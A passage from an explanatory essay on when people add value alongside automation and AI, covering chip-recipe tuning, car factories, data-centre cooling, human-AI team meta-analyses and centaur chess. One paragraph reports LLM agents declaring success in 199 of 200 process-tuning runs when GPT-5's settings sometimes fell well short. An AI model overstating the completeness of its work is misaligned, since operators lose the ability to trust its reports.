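The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a common method for problems where every trial is expensive. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the result of each untried recipe and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm tries a recipe whose predicted result is either good or highly uncertain, then updates the model. For example, if higher pressure has improved the hole so far, the algorithm might raise the pressure again, or it might test a new temperature in case that works better. These algorithms started with no information about plasma or etching.

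Kanarik and colleagues ran three such algorithms 100 times each and stopped almost every run once it had cost as much as the engineer's work. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer, and 11 of those used the same algorithm. The researchers let one run of a weaker algorithm continue, and it met the targets at a cost of $739,000.

### The engineer starts and the algorithm finishes

The engineers made quick progress at first and then got stuck. Near the target, the settings interact, so a change that corrects the hole's width can spoil its depth. Engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, while the algorithms could change all 11. Keren Kanarik said in an interview for Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023) that even experienced people seemed to choose settings almost at random near the target.

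The researchers therefore combined human and machine work. They gave an algorithm the winning engineer's results up to one of five points, labelled A to E, along with a narrower range of settings that the engineer considered worth searching. The engineer had no further say after the handover.

| Who developed the recipe | Cost to reach the target | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | $739,000 | One run that the researchers allowed to continue |
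| Engineer alone | $105,000 | The best of six engineers |
| Engineer, then algorithm | $52,000 | The median of 100 runs, with the best algorithm and handover point |

The timing of the handover mattered. At point A, the earliest, the algorithm that did best overall beat the engineer's cost in only 42% of runs, so handing over was more likely to waste money than save it. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a presentation by one of the study's authors, reports that 99% of runs beat the engineer with a later handover. Costs were lowest when the handover came at point C, and rose after that because the engineer kept paying for experiments that didn't help the algorithm much.

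The combination easily passes the best-of-either test, although the engineer's contribution was not oversight. Putting the person at the beginning of the process halved the cost in this contest, whereas rules on human oversight usually put a person at the end to check the machine's output.

Some of the engineer's contribution would be easy to copy. A random recipe from the engineer's narrower range of settings was about 90 times as likely to meet the targets as one from the full range. Random guessing within the narrower range would have beaten the engineer's cost about 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did when searching the full range. Once an engineer has written down such a range, a company can give it to an algorithm for similar jobs without asking the engineer again.

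### What the contest leaves uncertain

The $52,000 figure comes from one engineer's work on one simulated task. Savings varied when the researchers paired the algorithms with other people. Senior engineers generally made better partners, though one junior engineer did as well. The researchers could identify the best handover point only afterwards, but Kanarik says a wide range of handover points would still have saved money.

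The rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The algorithms submitted one recipe per batch, so each recipe cost $2,000, while an engineer who submitted four at a time paid $1,250 for each. In the solo contest, each algorithm began with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $32,000, nearly a third of the engineer's total. An algorithm that worked in batches, or started with fewer random recipes, might have come closer.

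Lam has a commercial interest in the result because it needs to develop recipes to show chipmakers what its machines can do. Gottscho said in a presentation that the hybrid approach "reduced chip development costs by 50%". That goes well beyond the study, in which the approach halved the cost of developing one simulated step, because making a chip takes hundreds of steps. Kanarik said in 2023 that Lam was already using the approach on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures.

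### Does newer AI still need the engineer?

Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with some engineering knowledge built in could take over earlier. Simulation is one way to provide that knowledge. Gottscho estimates that testing a recipe in the laboratory takes half a day and costs $1,000, while Lam's simulator takes eight minutes and costs 11 cents. A neural network trained to imitate the simulator takes about a thousandth of a second. An algorithm could therefore try thousands of recipes in simulation before using a wafer, although people still have to build the simulator and check it against real results.

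In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to work backwards from a desired hole to a recipe. They trained it first on an imitation of the machine and then on the machine itself, which was also simulated. It met Lam's six targets on the simulated machine after five rounds. They compare this with 84 for a senior engineer and at least 20 for the engineer and algorithm together.

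This result is weaker evidence for automation than it looks. The five rounds don't include the practice on the imitation machine. Gu and colleagues used synthetic data designed to resemble Lam's and took the human results from the earlier contest, so the engineers and the network may not have faced the same problem. The network also had human help, since for eight of the 11 settings its search range ran exactly from the lowest to the highest value in the ranges Lam's six engineers had used.

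Language models offer another route, because they can read manuals and have already learned some chemistry and physics. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used one to improve recipes for lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on a wafer. With ten trials per pattern, the model cut the average worst printing error on one type of layer from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres, while Bayesian optimisation cut it only to 17.9. But the language model could write new rules for particular shapes, while the Bayesian method could only adjust existing settings. All seven rival methods were computer programs, so the result doesn't show whether an engineer would have improved on the model.

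A model can also be wrong about whether it has finished. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 tune a simulated process that deposits very thin films. The process had only two settings, compared with 11 in Lam's contest. The agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs. But when GPT-5 started from a poor guess on the slowest process, its chosen settings produced an average of only 86% of the film growth they should have. A person might have noticed from a graph of the results that growth was still rising. Both models are old as of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

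*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test on a real machine. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote recipes for a mirror made of 30 pairs of thin layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The first mirror's layers were off by 20%. After two rounds of feedback from measurements, the error fell to 0.79%, within the 3% limit the researchers had set.

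The agent relied on people's earlier work, since another AI session had calculated its starting figures from the laboratory's records. The researchers also changed its instructions seven times, three times to add knowledge of the process that the records lacked. They had planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe for comparison but never did.

Penkov and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that used the opposite order to Lam's. An optimisation program first grew films on real equipment, and a person then followed rules drawn from the program's data. The person's film had a disorder score of 163, compared with 182 for the program's best (lower is better). This is only one comparison, but it suggests that people can sometimes improve on a machine by learning from it.

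Algorithms can now start with much more knowledge than those in Lam's contest. None of these experiments repeats that contest with a current model, so they don't show how much of the engineer's advantage is left.

### General Motors buys robots

Car factories have a longer record, and their results reflect the pressure of real competition. In the 1980s General Motors (GM) was losing customers to Japanese carmakers, and it spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment. Its chairman, Roger Smith, hoped robots would help it catch up, but the results were often poor. Press reports described robots at its new Detroit-Hamtramck plant painting each other instead of the cars.

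In 1982, GM closed its plant in Fremont, California, which had a reputation for absenteeism and bad workmanship. The plant reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota, which managed the plant. Most of its first workers came from the old plant, and the same union represented them.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John Krafcik began comparing NUMMI with other plants, and John Paul MacDuffie and Frits Pil later extended the work in an international study of car assembly. In the late 1980s, NUMMI needed about 19 hours of labour to assemble a car and had about 70 defects per 100 cars. One of GM's most automated plants needed about 34 hours and had well over 100 defects per 100 cars. A GM plant with hardly any robots also needed about 34 hours.

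Cutting 15 hours of work from each car would save a plant that builds 200,000 cars a year three million hours annually, equivalent to about 1,500 full-time jobs. GM's robots evidently hadn't saved nearly that much work. NUMMI also used robots, though fewer than GM's most automated plant, so the comparison suggests that what people did around the machines mattered more than the number of machines.

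Wider data support the same conclusion. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by Womack, Jones and Roos, who led the MIT research, estimated that automation explained only about a third of the differences in productivity between plants. MacDuffie's *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (1995) found that, among 62 plants, those that combined teamwork, extensive training and small stocks of spare parts had higher productivity and fewer defects than traditional mass-production plants.

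These comparisons are between organisations, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Toyota designed its cars to be easy to assemble, and NUMMI's managers could choose whom to rehire. The workers had also just been through a plant closure, which may have made them more willing to cooperate. But NUMMI is unusually good evidence of its kind, because the management changed while the building, the union and many of the workers stayed the same.

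NUMMI kept its methods for about 25 years, and GM struggled to spread them to its other factories. The plant closed in 2010, after GM went bankrupt and left the venture. So an efficient way of using people can last for decades under competition, but it doesn't guarantee that a factory survives.

### A cord that stops the line

Toyota lets any worker on the assembly line stop it. Its system works roughly like this:

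1. A worker who notices a problem, such as a missing bolt or a badly fitting door, pulls a cord above the line.
2. A light and a sound show the team leader where the problem is, while the line keeps moving.
3. If they solve the problem before the car leaves the workstation, the leader cancels the alarm.
4. If they don't, the line stops until they do.

Suppose a line builds one car a minute and a machine starts fitting a part crookedly. If nobody stops the line, an inspector finds the fault an hour later, and repairing 60 cars at half an hour each takes 30 hours of work. Stopping 500 workers for two minutes loses about 17 hours, so it's worth stopping the line at once. But if half of all stops were false alarms, the factory would lose about 33 hours for each real fault, which is more than the repairs would take. Toyota's system solves this problem by delaying the stop after a worker pulls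 the cord, so most pulls never stop the line.

This rule gives workers real power to oversee production. Unlike the Patriot crews, they don't have to depend on a machine's description, because a worker who fits doors all day can see whether a door fits well. The rule only works if managers welcome the alarms. At many traditional car plants, workers learned to let faulty cars go by because stopping the line could get them into trouble.

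Toyota applies the same idea to machines. Its founder's father, Sakichi Toyoda, built a loom that stopped when a thread broke, so one person could look after many looms. The machine detects the fault and a person works out the cause, which uses both better than having a person watch a machine that almost never fails.

### Tesla puts people back on the line

Tesla bought the NUMMI building in 2010 and later tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3 there. It aimed to build 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but by the end of March 2018 it was building about 2,000. On 13 April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated".

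Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and gave some jobs back to people. It also built another assembly line, with much less automation, in a large tent outside the factory. In the last week of June, it built just over 5,000 Model 3s.

One of the robots Tesla gave up on placed soft fibreglass mats on battery packs. Robots handle floppy materials badly, and this one often failed to pick the mats up. Tesla then discovered that the cars didn't need the mats, so the company gained more from somebody asking what they were for than it would have from improving the robot.

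When Tesla was under intense pressure to build cars faster, it used more people. This is strong evidence against the idea that competition always favours the more automated method. But it doesn't show how much the added workers improved production, since Tesla was also fixing its machines and had added an assembly line. The workers assembled cars rather than overseeing robots. Tesla also told shareholders that the change was temporary and that it still hoped to automate those tasks eventually. The lesson is limited to robots that weren't ready in 2018, and robots have improved since.

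### Google takes people out of the cooling loop

Google's data centres went in the opposite direction. Cooling their thousands of computers takes pumps, chillers and fans with many settings. The best combination depends on the weather and the computers' workload.

In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a system of neural networks could recommend better cooling settings. Staff decided whether to apply them. In a live test, the recommendations reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

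Google's data centre staff found that carrying out the AI's cooling recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 Google had given the AI direct control of cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the one that should use the least energy without breaking the safety limits. It discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against limits the operators have set. Operators can take back control at any time, which returns the cooling to conventional rules.

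| Stage | What people do | Reported saving in cooling energy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (2016) | Approve and carry out changes | Up to 40% |
| Direct control (2018) | Set limits, watch and take over if necessary | About 12% at first, rising to about 30% on average |

The ten-point gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of removing human approval at Google. The 40% is a maximum from one test, while the 30% is an average. DeepMind had also restricted the AI with direct control to a narrower range of settings for safety, which limited what it could save. The two stages covered different periods and sites, and the figures use different baselines. A fair comparison would give both versions the same limits in the same building and alternate between them.

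Direct control saved labour. The AI made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need more than nine hours a day. Under the reviewer rule, c was high for each small gain in efficiency, and q was probably low for routine adjustments. Google pays for its electricity and equipment, so it bears most of the cost if the AI gets the cooling wrong. Removing the reviewer and letting the AI act within limits therefore looks sensible, although all the evidence comes from Google.

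The savings also depend on the site. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in tests of a related DeepMind system in two other buildings.

### The ironies of automation

An operator who only takes over when the AI fails has a harder job than one who runs the cooling every day. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

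Her argument starts with designers who consider people unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. They also have to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult because people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites research that puts the limit at about half an hour. The operator is also expected to catch bad decisions by a computer that the company installed because it makes those decisions better or faster. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly leaks, the system may keep the pressure normal by pumping harder until it reaches its limit. By the time the operator sees the pressure drop, the leak is serious and there has been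 little warning.

Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without practice. Operators also need a feel for how the plant behaves, which they develop by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand, but that their successors won't have that experience. Companies can therefore overestimate how safe a system is, because its early record depends on skills operators learned before automation.

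The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows how hard a rare failure can be for operators to handle. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

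In that case, people overrode a machine that was responding correctly. This supports Bainbridge's point that people struggle with rare failures, but it also gives designers a reason to automate emergency responses further. She accepted that machines have to act first when there is no time for a person to think.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators help operators prepare for known faults but can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

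Keeping operators in practice costs money. If AI control saves a plant $1 million a year and operators run it by hand for one hour in every eight, the plant gives up about $125,000 of the savings. Managers see that cost in the accounts every month, but the practice helps only in a crisis, which may never come. A manager who has to cut costs will therefore find the practice easy to drop, even if it's worth the money.

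In 2014 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had set up about 100 workstations in Japan where people did by hand what machines could do. Toyota's managers worried that workers who only fed parts into machines would forget how to improve the machines. Lessons from making crankshafts by hand reportedly helped the company reduce waste and shorten its production line. In this example, manual practice preserved workers' skills and improved the machines, so Toyota benefited even without an emergency.

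Bainbridge's paper draws on experience and earlier research and contains no new experiment. Later evidence mostly supports her argument. For example, after the Polish doctors began using AI routinely, they found fewer growths without it than they had before. But her argument doesn't show that a plant with people is safer than one without. If operators have lost the skill to intervene, a company can train them or design a plant that shuts itself down safely when something fails.

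### Factories with almost nobody in them

Some manufacturers have tried to run factories with no people on the floor, which they call "lights-out" manufacturing because robots can work in the dark. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, and its production can run unattended for up to 30 days. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can make about one phone a second, around the clock, with no workers on the production lines.

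Both factories make large numbers of nearly identical products, which suits robots, but they still need people to maintain the machines, improve them and prepare them for new models. "Unstaffed" usually means only that nobody works on the production line during normal operation.

Such factories were still exceptions in 2025. Manufacturers installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But even South Korea, which had the most robots relative to its workforce, had only about one for every ten manufacturing workers. In January 2026 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai announced plans to use humanoid robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia, but not until 2028. They would start by putting parts in order for assembly.

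Chip factories are already highly automated, but mistakes there can be very expensive. Yanguas-Gil (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* that contamination can spread through several later steps before anyone detects it. An agent's error that ruins one mirror and wastes a few hours in a laboratory could, in a chip factory, ruin every wafer that follows until somebody notices.

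Such an agent cannot yet be left alone with the machine that Penkov and colleagues used. The machine's software enforces some safety limits, but a human operator has to apply the laboratory's rules on how fast power may rise and how long a run may last. A person must also authorise any new pair of materials. The researchers found 16 ways the connection between the agent and the machine could fail. For example, the machine accepted one form of command without carrying it out, so the agent treated a power supply as on when it was off.

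If the agent aborts a run, the machine needs about 30 seconds to shut down safely. A dialog box left open on the control computer can stall the shutdown until a person closes it. That is a reason to have somebody nearby for now, but engineers could fix the problem with a small software change.

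## When does a person add something to a machine, and for how long?

An engineer and an algorithm together halved the cost of tuning a simulated chip-making machine, but merchants who overruled a stocking tool cost their employer money. Two cases can't show which result is more common. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, gives a better idea.

### What 106 experiments found

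The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code, so the raw scores weren't comparable. The researchers converted them to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), with a correction for small samples. If teams average 74 on an exam, people alone average 70 and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.4.

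The experiments produced 370 of these comparisons. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On the exam, the average team would score 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better of the person and the AI.

Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People also made the final decision in over 95% of the teams, which may have helped when they were better than the AI and hurt when they were worse. Either way, if the AI keeps improving, a person's contribution is likely to be temporary, because the AI will eventually become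 better at the task.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams lost accuracy when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or a picture (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

The difference may be because creative work is easier to divide. A person can decide what a picture should show and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Approving or rejecting a machine's output is much the same, so the discouraging result for decisions is more relevant to oversight. But that result comes from tasks that researchers chose to study, which may not resemble work in a hospital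 or a bank.

### Newer AI, similar results

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no clear loss or gain in studies from 2022–23, which gave some reason to expect that teams would improve.

*AutoAnalysis*, which Vaccaro and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't support that hope. It covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The plausible range for the second figure, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the earlier estimate, so the result doesn't show that teams have got worse. Leaving out unusual experiments changes the second figure to −0.20.

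In the new analysis, teams did better against the best-of-either standard when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that people do best at subtasks that require an understanding of context or emotion, and AI at those that are repetitive, high-volume or data-driven. But the benefit of dividing the work needs confirming, because nobody assigned experiments at random to divide it or not, and the researchers tested many such patterns.

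*AutoAnalysis* also used AI for its own research. AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, while the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different companies may still make similar errors.

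### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Similar errors also limit what a person can add to a machine. Suppose a person and a machine both forecast tomorrow's temperature, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The standard deviation of the person's errors is σh (sigma-h) and that of the machine's is σm. The correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

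A combined forecast gives the person's figure a weight of w and the machine's a weight of 1 − w. Its average squared error is

w²σh² + (1 − w)²σm² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσm

At w = 0 the forecast is the machine's alone. Moving a little weight to the person changes the squared error at a rate of 2σm(ρσh − σm), which is negative when

ρ < σm/σh

If this condition holds, some weight on the person's forecast improves accuracy. If it doesn't, any positive weight makes the forecast worse or at best leaves it unchanged. The best weight is

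w = (σm² − ρσhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2ρσhσm)

The table shows what happens as the machine improves while the person stays the same, with σh = 2 degrees and ρ = 0.2.

| Machine's error (σm) | Best weight for the person | Squared error: machine alone | Squared error: best weight | Squared error: plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 14% | 1 | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.25 | 0.249 | 1.16 |
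| 0.4 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.12 |

When the person and the machine are equally good, a plain average of the two cuts the squared error by 40%. Once the machine's error falls to 1, the person can still reduce the squared error by about 9%, but only with the right weight, and a plain average raises it by 45%. When the machine's error is 0.5, the best possible reduction is about 0.3%, which would rarely cover the person's wages, and a plain average more than quadruples the squared error.

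The margin for mistakes shrinks as well. At σm = 1, giving the human's opinion any weight up to 29% improves on the machine, but at σm = 0.5 the limit is 2.6%. A forecaster who always gives their own opinion a weight of 10% therefore improves on the first machine's forecasts but makes the second's worse, even though their own skill is the same. This may partly explain the results of the experiments where the AI was stronger.

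Correlated errors can also remove the benefit. If ρ were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the person would add nothing even at σm = 1. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and machines may err together because they rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

A company that has records of past errors can estimate how much weight to give the person's judgment and the machine's, and let a formula apply it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) write in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that teams are known to do well when the person and the AI judge independently and a formula combines their answers. The stock analysts and diagnostic collectives described earlier contributed in this way. A person with the final say has to choose the weight themselves, and may not know how good the machine has become.

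The formula is limited because it gives the person the same weight every day. Someone who could tell when the machine was wrong might follow it on 99 days and overrule it on the hundredth, which would be worth far more than a fixed 1.3%. Chess players have been trying for decades to judge when to overrule the machine.

### Human-computer teams in chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. Later "freestyle" tournaments let people, programs and mixed teams, which became known as centaurs, compete against each other.

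Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a major freestyle chess tournament in 2005. They were rated 1685 and 1398, far below grandmaster level, but with three computers they beat teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Before the organisers revealed who was on the team, there was a rumour that Kasparov was behind it.

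Machines playing alone did less well. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that one program reached the later rounds without human help, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine then outclassed it. In 2007 a 32-processor computer called Mission Control, playing alone, won a qualifying event with 112 entrants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But it came sixth in the final, which a human-computer team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

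The quality of freestyle teams' moves suggests a smaller human contribution than their tournament wins do. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005–2008 and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves Stockfish rated best. But the computers did slightly better when the analysis ranked performances by the size of their errors. Many of those computers had more time to calculate, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the teams.

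The freestyle teams had probably lost their advantage by the late 2010s. In 2017 a program won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament isn't enough to date the change precisely, and Kasparov said that year that a team with a suitable operator could still beat the top computers.

### What is left in correspondence chess

People kept a useful role for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers freely and can spend days on a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes what he used to add. In one game, a published guide and the programs of the time favoured a line that would win a pawn but lead to a drawn ending. Edwards saw that another move led to a winning ending, too many moves ahead for the programs to find. In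 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with an opening move he had come up with himself and then checked by computer.

Opening research of this kind became the main part of the human role. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes it as a collaboration between player and program. Then neural-network programs became much stronger, and Edwards found it very hard to gain any advantage over opponents who also had them.

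One chess player spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game in the championship, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). He planned to manoeuvre behind a fixed wall of pawns until his opponent's position became indefensible. After dozens of moves, he had forced only part of the weakness he needed. Forcing the rest would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, long enough for a player to claim a draw under the rules of chess, and the game was drawn.

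Edwards became champion with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's apparent mistake in entering a move, the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding these cases, The Spectator counted one ordinary win in the remaining 120 games. In the next championship final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws (Uski, 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*). Nine wins came after one of the players died.

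These draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, because both sides had a person and a computer. If good play by both sides always leads to a draw, a person might improve the computer's play without changing the result. A better test would match human-computer teams against programs alone from unbalanced opening positions, which computer tournaments already use to avoid too many draws. But for a player, a draw is little reward for thousands of hours of work.

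The human role therefore lasted about a decade in freestyle chess and somewhat longer in correspondence chess. It disappeared even though the rules still allowed people to make every decision. Chess suits machines because its rules never change and both players can see the whole board. People may keep a role for longer in work where neither is true.

### Knowing when to overrule

A weaker partner may still have good ideas that nobody can identify in time. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested this with simulated teams that paired Maia, a program trained to imitate a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When the two preferred different moves, a "manager" program chose between them.

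Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 40% of the available points and a version of Leela of similar strength scored 35%. An expert chess program acting as manager raised the team's score to about 50%. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games raised it to 54%.

The expert would have scored 94% if it had chosen its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it picked moves only an expert could follow up, and then had to leave the next move to weaker players. A good supervisor therefore needs to know both the subject and how the particular machine behaves.

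The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and also strengthened the opponent. In the two most unequal teams, neither manager did better than Leela alone. But an "oracle", which could simulate how the opponent would reply, still improved the team considerably. Maia must therefore still have offered some better moves, although only a few mattered. The oracle exaggerates what a person could achieve, since no real supervisor can know the opponent's replies in advance.

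People might learn to recognise a machine's mistakes if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger and colleagues checked the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included any feedback on the correct answers. The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

Teams with feedback slightly outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = 0.12), and teams without it did worse (g = −0.17), although both figures could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to people who haven't learned when the AI tends to be wrong.

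None of these experiments assigned feedback at random, and only 24 comparisons combined it with explanations, so the idea is promising but needs a proper trial. Still, the results suggest that the meta-analysis underestimates reviewers who see thousands of cases and learn the results of each. They are less reassuring about jobs like air defence, where crews see very few real attacks.

### What can prolong a human role

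Private information helps because a person who knows something the machine doesn't will tend to make different errors from the machine's, which lowers ρ. Recording everything a person notices can be expensive, so a local agent who sees a house's view may stay useful long after a machine could in principle learn about the view.

New conditions can restore a person's contribution after it has almost disappeared. If the forecasting machine's error rises from 0.5 to 3 because the climate has changed, the best weight for the person's forecast rises from 1.3% to 74%. This assumes the person's own error stays at 2, which it may not, since the conditions are new to the person too. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams worked on cases unlike those the AI had trained on and still failed to beat the AI alone on any of three tasks. Developers can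 also retrain the machine for the new conditions, and the human role then shrinks again until the next change.

People easily lose their independence from the machines they work with, because they learn from them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in the New York Review of Books in 2010, Kasparov wrote that "humans today are starting to play more like computers". A player who learns good moves from a program becomes stronger, but is also more likely to miss whatever the program misses. An employer could check for this by measuring whether its staff and software increasingly fail on the same cases. If they do, the staff may be adding less than before, even if they have become more accurate.

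Having more time also kept people useful in chess for longer. Freestyle players had an hour or so for most of a game, while correspondence players could research a single opening for weeks. Edwards was still finding moves that programs had missed the year a program won the Ultimate Challenge. But extra time helps only while the person can learn something the machine can't. Once programs became strong enough, even two years of play produced almost no wins.

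### Checks against rare disasters

A human checker can also be worth keeping to catch rare but serious errors that barely affect average accuracy. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples and suggest scoring teams by the expected harm from their errors.

Suppose software makes 100,000 payments a year for a company. It gets 2,000 slightly wrong, which costs $100 each time, and about once a year it sends $20 million to a fraudster. A reviewer who costs $20 per payment stops half of these frauds but also wrongly holds up 500 good payments, at $100 each. Accuracy falls from 98% to 97.5%, so a study that counted only correct decisions would recommend dropping the reviewer. But the reviewer prevents an average of $10 million in fraud a year at a total cost of $2.05 million.

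If the fraud would happen only once in ten years, the reviewer would prevent an average of $1 million in losses a year and no longer be worth the cost. The break-even point is about once in five years, so a few years of the company's own records can't show whether the reviewer is worth paying for.

A narrower check is much easier to justify. If only 1,000 of the payments exceed $1 million, the company can have someone review just those. That costs about $20,000 a year and can stop the same frauds, so it is worthwhile even if one happens only once in a century. The reviewer also has more time for each payment and fewer routine ones to get through.

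Better software doesn't necessarily make this check less valuable, because it could eliminate all 2,000 small errors and still accept a convincing forged invoice. A reviewer who looks only at the same invoice would probably accept it too, but one who phones the supplier has a separate source of information.

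## What has kept people in place where removing them was cheaper?

A company may have someone phone the supplier before it pays a large invoice because the company itself would lose the money if the invoice were fake. Other people keep their jobs because the law requires them, and this changes how firms compete. Suppose that dropping one pilot from a long flight saves an airline $2,000, or $8 for each of 250 passengers. An airline that keeps the pilot when its rivals don't must charge $8 more or accept a lower profit. If the law requires every airline to keep the pilot, they all pay the $2,000 and none can use the saving to undercut the others.

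In the reviewer rule, such a law doesn't change λ or lower the reviewer's cost. It takes the choice away from the firm, which can be good or bad, since a law can force everyone to pay for a person who adds nothing.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

In the 1950s, a long-range airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment replaced the navigator and radio operator, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without a flight engineer. Regulators let automation replace those three crew members but kept the two pilots. European rules still require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US airlines must also have at least two.

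The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could save the industry $35 billion a year. Manufacturers have proposed a smaller first step. Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that some can rest. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots could manage the whole trip, because one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific hoped to start doing this in 2025.

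*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), used interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments to examine a proposal under which one pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Pilots can already nap during a flight, but for no more than 45 minutes, and they then need 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking the controls.

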